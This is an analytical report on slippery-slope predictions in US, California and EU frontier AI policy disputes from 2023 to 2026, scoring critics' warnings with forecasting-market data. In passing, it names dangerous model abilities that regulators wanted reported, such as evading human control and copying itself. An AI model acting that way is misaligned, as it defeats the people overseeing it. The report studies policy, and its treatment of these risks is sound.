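# Slippery-slope predictions in the fights over frontier AI laws, and how they turned out

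## The laws in dispute and the predictions made about them

Since 2023 the United States government, the state of California and the European Union have each drawn up rules for the companies that build the most capable AI models. Many of these rules only require a developer to tell a government about a model or publish a plan for managing its dangers, and leave the developer free to release it. Opponents have often objected less to those duties than to what they expected to follow: government licenses for AI, an end to models that anyone can download, or state control of the companies. These are slippery-slope predictions, meaning claims that adopting a modest measure will make a much stronger one more likely later. Supporters of regulation have made them too, mostly about federal efforts to displace state AI laws.

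### Frontier models, and why 2023

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. An early definition comes from *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by 24 authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies. It defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model learns from broad data, and people can adapt it to many tasks. Its examples of dangerous abilities included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control. The word "could" was deliberate, because many of the duties the paper proposed would apply before anyone knew whether a given model was dangerous.

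The paper gave three reasons for treating these models differently from other AI. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, so a developer may not know what its model can do. Safeguards against misuse are hard to make reliable once a model is in public use. And the abilities spread quickly through theft, leaks or open release.

The paper acknowledged that its definition was too loose for a regulation. Lawmakers mostly settled on a cruder test that the paper had suggested as a starting point, the amount of computation used in training. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences (Federal Register, 2023). California's SB 53 has the same general threshold of 10^26 and reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue (AGORA, *California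 SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

Lawmakers took up AI regulation when they did because of new products. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023 that public discussion of AI had advanced dramatically since ChatGPT came out (Altman 2023, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*). Senator Richard Blumenthal opened the hearing by recalling what happens "when technology outpaces regulation", and named the exploitation of personal data and the spread of disinformation (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*).

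Altman then proposed stricter regulation than any frontier AI law since enacted in the United States. He wanted the government to set up an agency to license the most capable AI systems, with the power to revoke a developer's license. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* treated this proposal as the centerpiece of his testimony. Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a research institute, also told the Senate that the country needed a licensing regime. Senators Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included one in a bipartisan framework, as *Certified Safe* (2024) recounts. So when opponents of AI laws warned of licensing, they could point to prominent people who were asking for it.

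### Steps of government power over a model

Anderljung and colleagues arranged the options for enforcing safety standards from industry self-regulation, through enforcement by a public authority, to licensing. The measures of the following three years need a finer scale, given here from weakest to strongest:

1. Voluntary testing leaves the choice with the developer, who may let officials examine a model or may decline. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 stops here. Under the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), companies can give federal agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
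2. A reporting duty obliges the developer to hand over information, with no need for permission. Executive Order 14110 reached this step. It rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, and it covered training plans, the protection of a model's parameters and the results of safety tests.
3. Published safety plans put the developer's own promises in public view and bind it to keep them. SB 53 reached this step, and it also obliges developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *California’s SB 53*, describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI.
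4. Outside audits bring in a third party to check whether the developer complies. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, refused to sign, would have required one every year from 2026, according to the final text from the California Legislature.
5. A power to order corrections or block a release lets a public authority act against a model, although the developer needs no approval beforehand. The EU has reached this step. The European Commission, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, lists the power to require changes that reduce risk, to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and to request that it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. SB 1047 would have reached the same step. It forbade release where there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and a court could have ordered a developer to modify,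 shut down or delete a model if the state attorney general sued, as the law firm Foley & Lardner explained.
6. Licensing means that a developer must have the government's permission before it trains or releases a model. None of the main measures reached this step.
7. Direct command puts a particular company under orders. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline to comply, as ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported.

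Under a blocking power, a developer may release its model unless an official forbids it, whereas a licensing rule makes the developer wait for an official's approval. Some critics also warn of de facto licensing, in which no law requires permission but developers cannot in practice release a model without it.

Governments do not have to take these steps in order. In the spring of 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested a system in which the government would approve AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes how the White House backed away from that idea before issuing the June order, which states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also reads the order as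 stopping short of licensing. Less than two weeks after Trump signed it, his administration was giving Anthropic direct orders. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the export restrictions lasted until 30 June.

One important measure falls outside the scale because it concerns states and puts no duty on developers. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge such laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the ones it found onerous. It also called for a federal statute to preempt, or override, such laws. Loeb & Loeb's *President Trump’s Executive Order on “Ensuring a National Policy Framework”* (2025) points out that a president cannot preempt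 state law alone.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with its reporting duty | Federal Register |
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | Newsom |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | Congressional Research Service |
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties begin for general-purpose AI models, the AI Act's term for models that can do many different tasks | European Commission |
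| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | Future of Privacy Forum |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs the preemption order | White House |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409, with its voluntary testing | Federal Register |
| Mid-June 2026 | Anthropic takes two models offline on federal orders | ABC News |
| 30 June 2026 | The Trump administration lifts the restrictions on Anthropic's models | Miller |
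| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission gains its powers to enforce the EU duties | European Commission |

### The camps

Seven camps did most of the arguing. Trade groups feared for the industry's growth. The California Chamber of Commerce said that SB 1047 would have stifled innovation and put the state's place as a global hub at risk (CalChamber, 2024). Investors feared that compliance costs and lawsuits would fall hardest on the startups they fund. Libertarian scholars feared that an office set up to collect reports would end up deciding who may build AI. Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, feared that the law would hold them responsible for what strangers did with altered copies.

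Albergotti (2025) reported in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* that several AI companies feared SB 53 would be the first step toward much heavier rules, while Anthropic backed the bill and feared that without it companies would have reason to put growth ahead of safety.

Safety groups feared that developers would release models capable of catastrophe with no binding duty to prevent it. Three of them, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, had sponsored SB 1047. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), they called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world. State legislators such as Scott Wiener, the San Francisco Democrat who wrote both California bills, feared that government would act only after a disaster, and later that Washington would override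 state laws without replacing them. Newsom rejected the bill but agreed with Wiener that California must not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

### The parts of a slippery-slope prediction

Only some of these fears are slippery-slope predictions. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh defines a slippery slope as any situation in which decision A, which you might find appealing, materially raises the probability that other people will bring about decision B, which you oppose. A complete prediction therefore has a first measure (A), an endpoint (B) and a path, which is the steps by which A is supposed to produce B.

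Volokh focuses on how one step could lead to the next, since a slippery slope is only a metaphor until someone explains the mechanism. His main example is the claim that gun registration will lead to confiscation. Registration might change attitudes by leading people to see gun ownership as a privilege granted by the state. It might seem too small to bother fighting, and so might each small step after it. It might give gun-control campaigners momentum, or discourage people from buying guns until there are too few owners to resist at the polls. It might make confiscation cheaper, because the police would know which houses to search. It might also remove a legal obstacle, because the register could supply the probable cause that a search requires. Volokh finds only the last two fairly plausible, and leaves the others as possibilities that may matter more in other disputes.

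An opponent of Executive Order 14110 could similarly argue that its reporting duty would end in licensing. An office that already receives the test results of every large model, the opponent could say, would need little extra effort to start demanding good results before release.

A slippery-slope argument is about what other people will do later, so a legislator's sincere promise to stop at reporting does not answer it. Showing that reporting and licensing differ in principle is not enough either, because Volokh asks whether later voters, judges and legislators are likely to draw the line there. He also allows that a first measure can make the endpoint less likely. SB 53 may be an example, because Albergotti had heard that the White House saw the bill as another reason to push for a federal block on state AI regulation.

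Volokh concentrates on legislatures and courts, and says only that much of his analysis may carry over to executive decisions. This limits its use here because three of the American measures in the table are executive orders, which a new president can cancel on the first day in office, as Trump did with Biden's.

These predictions can defeat a law whether or not they are right. Volokh uses the term "slippery slope inefficiency" for cases where a measure may be good in itself, and many people may agree that it is, but it fails because some swing voters fear what it will lead to. He also thinks it can be rational to start out opposed to even a minor proposal when its backers want a much broader one. By that reasoning, the calls for licensing in May 2023 gave people a reason to distrust the reporting duty that followed in October. Anderljung and colleagues gave them another reason when they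 wrote, in support of voluntary schemes, that such schemes often serve as the foundation for other kinds of regulation.

An objection to a measure's direct burden differs from a slippery-slope prediction because it would stand even if nothing followed from the law. The fight over SB 53 included both. An analyst writing for Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, objected to the bill as it stood, complaining that it "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". OpenAI told lawmakers that they might be creating the "CEQA of AI innovation", referring to California's environmental review law of 1970. In Albergotti's account, CEQA looked like a simple requirement but led to long court battles that hobbled building in the state. OpenAI's warning was a slippery-slope prediction, though a slightly odd one, because the first measure and the endpoint are the same statute, before and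 after decades of litigation.

Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 all concern the bill itself. He thought it might give the public a false sense of security by covering only the largest and most expensive models, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. Many people who had predicted a slippery slope welcomed the veto, but nothing in his message indicates that he shared their prediction.

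## How to score a prediction that one law will lead to another

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so nobody will find out whether the warnings about where it would lead were right. Other warnings were about measures that did take effect, and there is now a short record to compare those warnings with.

### Five questions and five verdicts

Scoring a prediction starts with five questions: what endpoint the speaker named, by what date they expected it, whether it arrived, whether it came by the path they described, and whether it would have come without the first measure. Speakers rarely gave a date, so this report uses December 2026 as the deadline when they didn't.

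The answers lead to one of five verdicts:

- Right by the stated path: the endpoint arrived, and the first measure helped to bring it about in the way the speaker described.
- Right endpoint by another path: the endpoint arrived, but through a different law, power or chain of events.
- Partly right: a weaker or narrower version of the endpoint arrived.
- Not borne out by December 2026: the first measure had a fair chance to produce the endpoint, and the endpoint did not arrive. It may still come later.
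- Untested: the first measure never took effect or ended too early, or the endpoint was so vague that no event could count against it.

How the second law came about matters because a slippery-slope prediction is usually a reason to vote against the first. Suppose an opponent says that a reporting duty will lead to licensing, and licensing is then introduced under an unrelated power. The opponent predicted the outcome correctly, but defeating the reporting duty would not have prevented it.

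### The slope effect

Volokh's definition already contains the quantity to measure, the increase in the endpoint's probability. The size of that increase is the slope effect:

slope effect = P(endpoint | measure) − P(endpoint | no measure)

The first term is the probability of the endpoint if the measure passes, and the second is its probability if the measure fails. The table uses invented numbers to show that we can learn little about the difference between these probabilities from the fact that an endpoint occurred.

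| Invented case | P(licensing) with a reporting duty | P(licensing) without it | Slope effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public alarm is already driving licensing | 60% | 58% | +2 points |
| Licensing is unlikely, but the duty eases the way | 10% | 2% | +8 points |
| The duty satisfies the demand for regulation | 15% | 25% | −10 points |

In the case of public alarm, the duty raises the chance of licensing only from 58 to 60 percent, yet its opponents would seem right if licensing arrived. Where the duty eases the way, it makes licensing five times as likely, but the chance is still only 10 percent, so the opponents will probably seem wrong even though their argument is stronger here.

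A small slope effect can still justify opposition if the endpoint is bad enough. *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2011) starts from the proposal that Bayesian decision theory, which weighs outcomes by their probability and value, can separate strong slippery-slope arguments from weak ones. Its three experiments suggest that people redraw the boundary of a category after accepting a new case into it, and that the similarity between the start and end of the slope matters. By that reasoning, a law that requires reporting test results would more plausibly lead to one that requires good results than to state ownership.

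The formula compares what happens with the measure to what would happen without it, and we can observe only one of the two. In a footnote that Fallacy Files' *Slippery Slope* quotes, Volokh feared that historical case studies would be "more controversial than persuasive", because it is so hard to show that one legal change caused another. We therefore have to rely on indirect evidence. It counts in favor of a slope if officials cite the first measure when they take the next step, or use the office or legal power it created. If governments that never adopted the first measure take the same next step, that is evidence against a slope.

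### Putting a number on a forecast

When someone states a probability, the Brier score is a simple way to grade it. The score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely certain forecast of the wrong outcome scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

Before Governor Newsom decided on SB 1047, Manifold, a site where people bet mostly with play money, showed a 26% chance that the bill would become law (*Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?*). Newsom vetoed it, so that forecast scores 0.26², or about 0.068. The following year, Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* at one point showed a 47% chance. California did pass one, so that forecast scores 0.53², or about 0.281, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast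 would have scored.

Campaigners almost never attach a probability to a warning, so nobody can give their warnings a Brier score. Forecasting sites help fill the gap. On 17 May 2023, the day after Altman asked senators for a licensing agency, Metaculus, a site that combines many people's estimates, opened several questions about where American AI policy would go. One was *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models* (2023), with a deadline at the end of 2025. The estimate was 10% when 43 people had taken part, and 0.1% in a later reading. Manifold's thinly traded copy, under the same title, stood at 21%. Neither the US nor California required such a license by the deadline.

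Another question from the same day, Metaculus' *Will the US restrict access outside the US to some APIs* (2023), was about foreign customers' access to generative AI over the internet. It stood at 22% at one point and had the same deadline, which passed without a restriction. Less than six months later, the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models. Someone who predicted a restriction by the deadline was therefore wrong, but would look prescient if they had given no date.

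Forecasters also estimated the chances of the milder measures. Good Judgment Open's *Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)* showed a 58.8% chance that New York's law on frontier developers would be enacted by early February 2026, and it was. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation* showed a final estimate of 1% that a federal law substantively regulating AI would be enacted before 2026, and Congress passed none.

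| Event | Forecast | Happened? | Brier score | Site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| License to train large models, before 2026 | 10% | No | 0.010 | Metaculus |
| The same event | 21% | No | 0.044 | Manifold |
| Limits on foreign access to AI services, before 2026 | 22% | No | 0.048 | Metaculus |
| SB 1047 becomes law | 26% | No | 0.068 | Manifold |
| California AI safety law in 2025 | 47% | Yes | 0.281 | Manifold |
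| New York's RAISE Act becomes law | 58.8% | Yes | 0.170 | Good Judgment Open |
| Substantive federal AI law, before 2026 | 1% | No | 0.0001 | RAND Forecasting Initiative |

The two worst scores are for state laws that passed. In this small sample, forecasters underestimated the chances of modest state laws and were right to doubt that licensing would arrive by the end of 2025. I would not rely heavily on this result, because the forecasts were taken at different lengths of time before their deadlines, and a late forecast needs little foresight. For example, the 118 forecasters in Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) finished at 1%, which is a nearly perfect score, but they could revise their estimate until the day after the veto.

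None of these figures is a slope effect, because each is a single probability. One market with 16 traders comes closer. Manifold's *Will SB 1047 become law?* combined the fate of the bill with the question whether Meta would release its Llama 4 model, or an equivalent, under an open-source license. Traders gave 4% to the bill passing with an open release and 4% to it passing without one. They gave 71% to the bill failing with an open release and 21% to it failing without one. Dividing each pair gives the two terms of the formula:

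P(no open release | law) = 4 / (4 + 4) = 50%

P(no open release | no law) = 21 / (71 + 21) ≈ 23%

The difference is about 27 points in the direction that the bill's opponents warned of, but moving a single percentage point between the two 4% answers would change it to roughly 15 or 40. It also doesn't show that the traders expected the law to cause the closure. For example, if a model helped somebody carry out an attack, California might be more likely to pass the bill and Meta less likely to release its next model, even if neither decision affected the other.

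Some of the larger predicted outcomes could still happen. Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025) showed a 10% chance that the government would have the power to stop a frontier model's deployment before 2028. A list of related questions beside Manifold's *Will the US require a license to develop frontier AI models* showed an 82% chance of testing requirements by 2028 but only a 17% chance of an AI regulator modeled on the Food and Drug Administration by the end of 2027. Traders evidently thought testing rules were very likely but did not expect such a regulator to follow quickly.

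### Where the record is thin or misleading

Many first measures ended before they could lead to further laws. Executive Order 14110 lasted less than 15 months, and SB 1047 never took effect. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a license to export the parameters of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration dropped it that May, just before it was due to take full effect (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls*, 2025). Predictions about what these measures would have led to are mostly untested, and so are bets that depended on them, such as Manifold's *Assuming SB 1047 is passed, will the "compute threshold" of 10^26 flop*, which was about whether California would later raise the amount of training computation at which the law applied.

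Even the measures that survived have had little time to lead to other laws. Fallacy Files judges a warning by Clarence Darrow, a defense lawyer in the 1925 trial of a Tennessee teacher for teaching evolution, after more than ninety years, whereas the EU has had its enforcement powers over general-purpose models for four months. A law that leads to another by changing public attitudes could take a decade to do so. "Not borne out by December 2026" therefore counts less against a prediction of that kind than against a claim that officials would abuse a power as soon as they had it.

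Vague endpoints cause more trouble than short periods, and "licensing" causes the most. In July 2026, after the administration had lifted its restrictions on Anthropic, Fortune (2026) still described the United States as running "essentially a licensing regime" for frontier AI, though no statute required a license to train a model. Someone who had predicted licensing in 2023 could claim success by Fortune's description but would fail under the wording of the Metaculus question. The RAND question on export controls excludes controls limited to one company, so an order addressed only to Anthropic would not count.

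Careful wording can make a vague claim testable. Opponents of SB 1047 called it an effective ban on large open models, and its supporters denied this. Manifold's *If CA 1047 passes, will we see a cluster of open-source models* made the dispute testable by counting models. Four times as many open models just below the law's cutoff as above it would be one sign of an effective ban, while a steady spread across the cutoff would be evidence against one. The test was never used because the bill was vetoed, but it was a better statement of the claim than most of the speeches.

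Even a carefully worded forecast can be hard to score. Metaculus annulled its question *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024), about a model crossing the 10^26 threshold. The estimate stood at 90%, but forecasters got no score. Bettors on New York's RAISE Act disagreed over whether the bill the governor signed was still the one they had bet on. The person running Manifold's market asked two AI models, and both answered that it had become law.

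Several predictions can also depend on the same event. The veto of SB 1047 left warnings about open models, lawsuits and a growing regulator untested. The June 2026 order against Anthropic seems to confirm separate warnings about licensing, export limits and state control, but counting it as three successes would give one administration's decision three times the weight it should have.

Finally, a warning can prompt a safeguard that keeps the prediction from coming true. Critics of SB 1047 objected that its "kill switch" would require developers to be able to shut down altered copies of a model in strangers' hands. The amended text covered only copies that the developer controlled, according to a comment on Manifold's *Will California AI bill (SB-1047) be signed into law*. Another commenter thought the critics had misread the original, which already limited the duty to copies in a person's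 custody or control. The warning may have helped to remove a real danger, or the danger may never have existed, and the final text would look much the same in both cases.

The plan for a new regulator is a similar case. Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes that the amended SB 1047 replaced a proposed sub-agency with a nine-member board and gave some tasks to an existing state agency. Nobody knows what the original version would have done, so any warning that the sub-agency would expand its own powers is neither a success nor a failure. It belongs with the untested claims, with a note of the change it may have caused.

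### NetChoice's warning about the Biden order

On the day Biden signed Executive Order 14110, NetChoice, an advocacy group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, responded with *Biden Releases AI Red Tape Wishlist in New Executive Order*. In it, NetChoice's vice president and general counsel, Carl Szabo, said that the order would significantly expand federal power over American innovation and that every AI investment could now be "shut down at the whims of government bureaucrats".

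Szabo's warning went further than other trade groups' criticism. FedScoop's *Tech groups push back on Biden AI executive order* (2023) reports that the US Chamber of Commerce saw promise in the order but complained of short, overlapping deadlines, while the Software & Information Industry Association gave it "top-level support" but thought some requirements poorly matched to the risks. These groups mostly objected to the order's direct burden. Some NetChoice members also belonged to groups that welcomed the order (Axios, 2023), which bears on Szabo's motives but not on whether the warning was accurate.

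Szabo named an endpoint, officials shutting down AI investments, but gave no date and said little about how it would happen. The order required developers to share safety test results with the government, and the statement does not explain how that would lead to a power to shut anything down. A later statement, NetChoice's *Biden’s AI Red Tape Wishlist Gets Congressional Oversight*, warned of what would happen if agencies implemented the order "as Biden desires". That is closer to a slippery-slope prediction because it depends on what officials would do next.

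Taken literally, the October statement means that the order itself exposed AI investments to arbitrary closure. On that reading, the prediction was not borne out, because the reporting duty did not require developers to get permission or let an official block a release over a test result he disliked. Testing this claim did not take decades, since Szabo described a risk that began when the order was signed.

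Szabo could instead have meant that agencies would gradually build a shutdown power on top of the reports. That prediction is untested because Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Agencies had no such power by then, but that is weak evidence of what they would have done with another four years.

The most generous reading ignores the order of events and scores only the predicted endpoint, that Washington would become able to halt a company's AI on officials' judgment. The verdict then changes to "right endpoint by another path", because Anthropic took two models offline in June 2026 after the Commerce Department invoked export controls. Lawfare considered the legal grounds far from clear, which lends some support to the word "whims". But if the endpoint includes "any investment in AI", the verdict changes to "partly right", because the restrictions covered two models from one company and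 ended within three weeks.

The slope effect is probably close to zero even on the generous reading. Biden's order had been gone for almost 17 months, and the export-control system was older than the order, so blocking the reporting duty in 2023 would have left that system in place. Szabo's sentence also begins with "this order", so the literal reading fits it best, and on that reading the prediction did not come true.

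## From reporting duties to licensing: the 2023 executive order and its successor

Other critics of Executive Order 14110 gave more detail than Szabo, and most focused on section 4.2, which contained the order's binding duties for AI developers.

### What section 4.2 required

The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose two reporting duties. One fell on companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or had shown an intention to develop one. This meant a model with at least tens of billions of parameters that was, or could easily become, very good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Under the text in the Federal Register, a developer had to keep the government informed about:

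- its current and planned training runs, and how it protected them from attack;
- who owned and held the model's weights, meaning its trained parameters, and how they guarded them;
- the model's results in red-team tests, in which testers look deliberately for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done about them.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any results they had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

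The other duty fell on anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster. They had to disclose its existence, location and computing power. The cutoff was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in a single data center with fast connections between the machines. At full speed, a cluster of exactly that size would take about eleven and a half days to perform the 10^26 operations at which a model had to be reported, so the duty covered facilities that could train such a model within weeks. Commerce could revise both thresholds, and California's lawmakers later borrowed the 10^26 figure for models.

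The order cited the Defense Production Act as its authority without naming a section. Chilson (2024), in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, thought section 705 was the most likely source. That section lets the president demand information, require reports and inspect records to administer the act, and it specifically allows studies of whether American industry can support national defense. Commerce did rely on section 705 when it later proposed a detailed rule in the Federal Register (2024). It reasoned that makers of military equipment, satellites and security software were adopting AI, so officials needed to know which models were available and whether they were reliable and secure.

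Section 705 is a power to collect information, so turning the reporting requirement into the predicted licensing requirement would have required a different legal power.

### What the critics expected to follow

Many of the critics' arguments appear in *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), the transcript of a hearing held by the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability on 21 March 2024. Nancy Mace, the South Carolina Republican who chaired the hearing, said that the order used emergency powers even though AI was not a temporary emergency, because it was not going away. She said the new powers therefore had "no logical sunset".

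Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, came closest to predicting licensing, though she did not say that Commerce or Congress would create a license. She told the subcommittee that the order moved the United States from a permissionless approach toward a "permissioned" one, and that developers would take even its vague passages as a signal to ask the government first. She added that the administrative state is unlikely to return power once it has been given it. She also described the order as making developers submit to government-run red teaming, when it required them to report test results, and this made the order look closer to licensing than it was.

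Neil Chilson, who ran AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, objected mainly on legal grounds. He argued that the Defense Production Act exists to increase production, that it cannot replace legislation, and that there was no emergency because American companies already led the world in AI. He wrote that the order would produce many filings and "a legal precedent for unilateral Presidential regulation of the economy". When Mace asked whether a president could use the same reasoning to demand secrets from firms in any emerging field, he answered that the order had no limiting principle and that people would probably "continue to walk down this road".

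In his written testimony, Chilson also predicted more specifically that the voluntary guidance the order asked agencies to write could become binding without a new statute. If a company falsely claims to follow a guideline, the Federal Trade Commission, where Chilson had been chief technologist, may treat the claim as deception. The commission can also use accepted best practices to decide whether a company's conduct was unfair, and courts can adopt a testing standard as the measure of negligence. Chilson had seen the commission turn advice into obligations in data security cases, which makes his prediction better supported than most, although binding standards are still less restrictive than licensing.

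Twenty state attorneys general had written to the Commerce Secretary on 2 February 2024. They argued, in Mace's summary, that the act lets the government promote production but not "gatekeep and regulate" new technologies. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, read the subcommittee their warning that a closed-door "bureaucratic and nebulous supervisory process" would entrench large incumbents. Thierer himself worried about the rest of the order, which he thought had given every federal agency permission to regulate AI without instruction from Congress.

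The legal argument continued until the order's last weeks. In *Executive Orders on AI*, a paper for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, Mehra (2025) called section 4.2 a "problematic precedent" for using the act to regulate AI. Her history of the act is some evidence that its scope can expand. In 1950 "national defense" meant military and atomic energy operations. Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure after the attacks of September 2001. Congress made those changes openly, but Mehra also found that presidents of both parties had stretched the act on their own. Trump used it to keep meat-processing plants open during the pandemic, and Biden used it to speed up supplies of baby formula.

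| Critic | Main objection to the order as it stood | What they expected to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Mace | Illegal use of emergency powers | Powers with no natural end |
| Huddleston | The president was bypassing Congress | Developers asking permission first, and agencies keeping their new authority |
| Chilson | No authority under the Defense Production Act | More regulation by presidents, and guidance that becomes binding |
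| Attorneys general | The act is for promoting production | Closed-door supervision that favors large companies |
| Thierer | Overreach beyond what Congress allowed | A new regulatory regime spread across the agencies |
| Mehra | The act's definition of national defense does not stretch this far | A precedent for regulating AI under the act |

Only Huddleston's prediction resembles licensing. The others feared that presidents would regulate by decree or that agencies would supervise AI companies indefinitely, so their predictions shouldn't be judged wrong because no licensing requirement followed.

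Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, the Democrats' witness, rejected the word "overreach" and called the order preparation. She said the president had turned to the Defense Production Act because Congress had not acted, and that legislation would remove the problem. Her reply did not answer the objection about precedent, since presidents would often be able to regulate if inaction by Congress were enough to justify it.

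### What became of the reporting duty

Commerce began with a mandatory survey, which it sent on 26 January 2024 to the companies it believed were developing or planning such models. Its proposed rule of 11 September 2024 would have made the reports quarterly. A company would have had to email the department about any training run or cluster it planned for the next six months that exceeded the thresholds, and would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions. Companies with nothing further to report would have had to confirm that for seven quarters before they could stop.

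The department estimated in the Federal Register that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds, and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. If there were 15, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's work. This was a small direct burden for companies spending enormous sums on computing, which helps explain why critics talked so much about what would come next.

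The department's proposal expanded the order's reporting requirements a little. The order listed three kinds of information, and the department added a fourth, covering anything else about a model's safety and reliability or about risks to national security. Its questions also "may not be limited to" the listed topics. But the department proposed to narrow the definition of a large cluster by tripling the required connection speed. None of these changes gave it the power to stop a release.

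Comments on the proposal closed on 11 October 2024. Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as he had promised during his campaign. No final rule appears to have come out before then.

The revocation counts against the claim that agencies rarely give power back. Mace was right that the order had no end date, but a newly elected president revoked it within 15 months, before the Commerce Department had finished writing its rule. The underlying authority survived, because the Defense Production Act was still in place and a 2012 executive order had already delegated the relevant part of it to Commerce. A later president could therefore send AI companies another survey, which supports Chilson's worry about precedent more than Huddleston's about permission.

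The prediction that section 4.2 would lead to licensing is therefore untested. Chilson's prediction about guidance is also untested, because the commission and the courts had little time to build on documents written under the order.

While the mandatory duty was being drafted and then dropped, NIST made voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not cover other frontier companies or make the test results public. The agreements later became important in the argument over the next order.

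### The June 2026 order, step by step

By the spring of 2026, the administration that had revoked the reporting duty was discussing a stronger requirement. Hassett's suggestion went furthest, proposing an approval process modeled on the Food and Drug Administration's. According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), the White House's May draft already ruled out mandatory licensing, and the final text kept the exclusion. The White House had therefore rejected mandatory licensing before the public fight over the draft began.

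The White House had invited AI executives to the Oval Office for a signing in late May, but canceled it after a night of lobbying by prominent technology figures. Lennett names Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said publicly that he did not want a "blocker" to get in the way of America's lead over China.

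He signed a very similar order on 2 June. The main change was to cut the government's early access to a model from up to 90 days to up to 30. Predictions that rules only ever tighten don't fit this episode well, since a voluntary measure became milder after its opponents had seen it.

Section 3 of the order, in the text that the White House published, works in this sequence:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark, or set of tests, for what an AI model can do in cyber operations.
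2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on meets that standard.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose the partners who will get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

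As worded, the order has partners receive the model after the 30 days and before the public, and it sets no limit on how long they may have it first. A developer that followed every step could therefore wait well over a month between showing its model to the government and selling it. Several accounts, including JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026), instead describe the 30 days as a period before public release.

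The order's exclusion of licensing is also narrower than a ban. It provides only that nothing "in this section" authorizes a licensing or preclearance requirement, though Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) describes it as explicitly prohibiting both. A later clause leaves every agency's existing legal authority intact, so officials could not cite the order as grounds for a license but could still require one under another law that allowed it. Within two weeks the administration had used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline.

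Critics of the order came from different sides. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that it was voluntary and did "almost nothing" to protect Americans, while Thierer called it a win for the military-industrial complex. The Congressional Research Service saw practical gaps in the voluntary design, because a major developer could decline to take part and 30 days might be too short to find the risks.

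### A framework that the public has not seen

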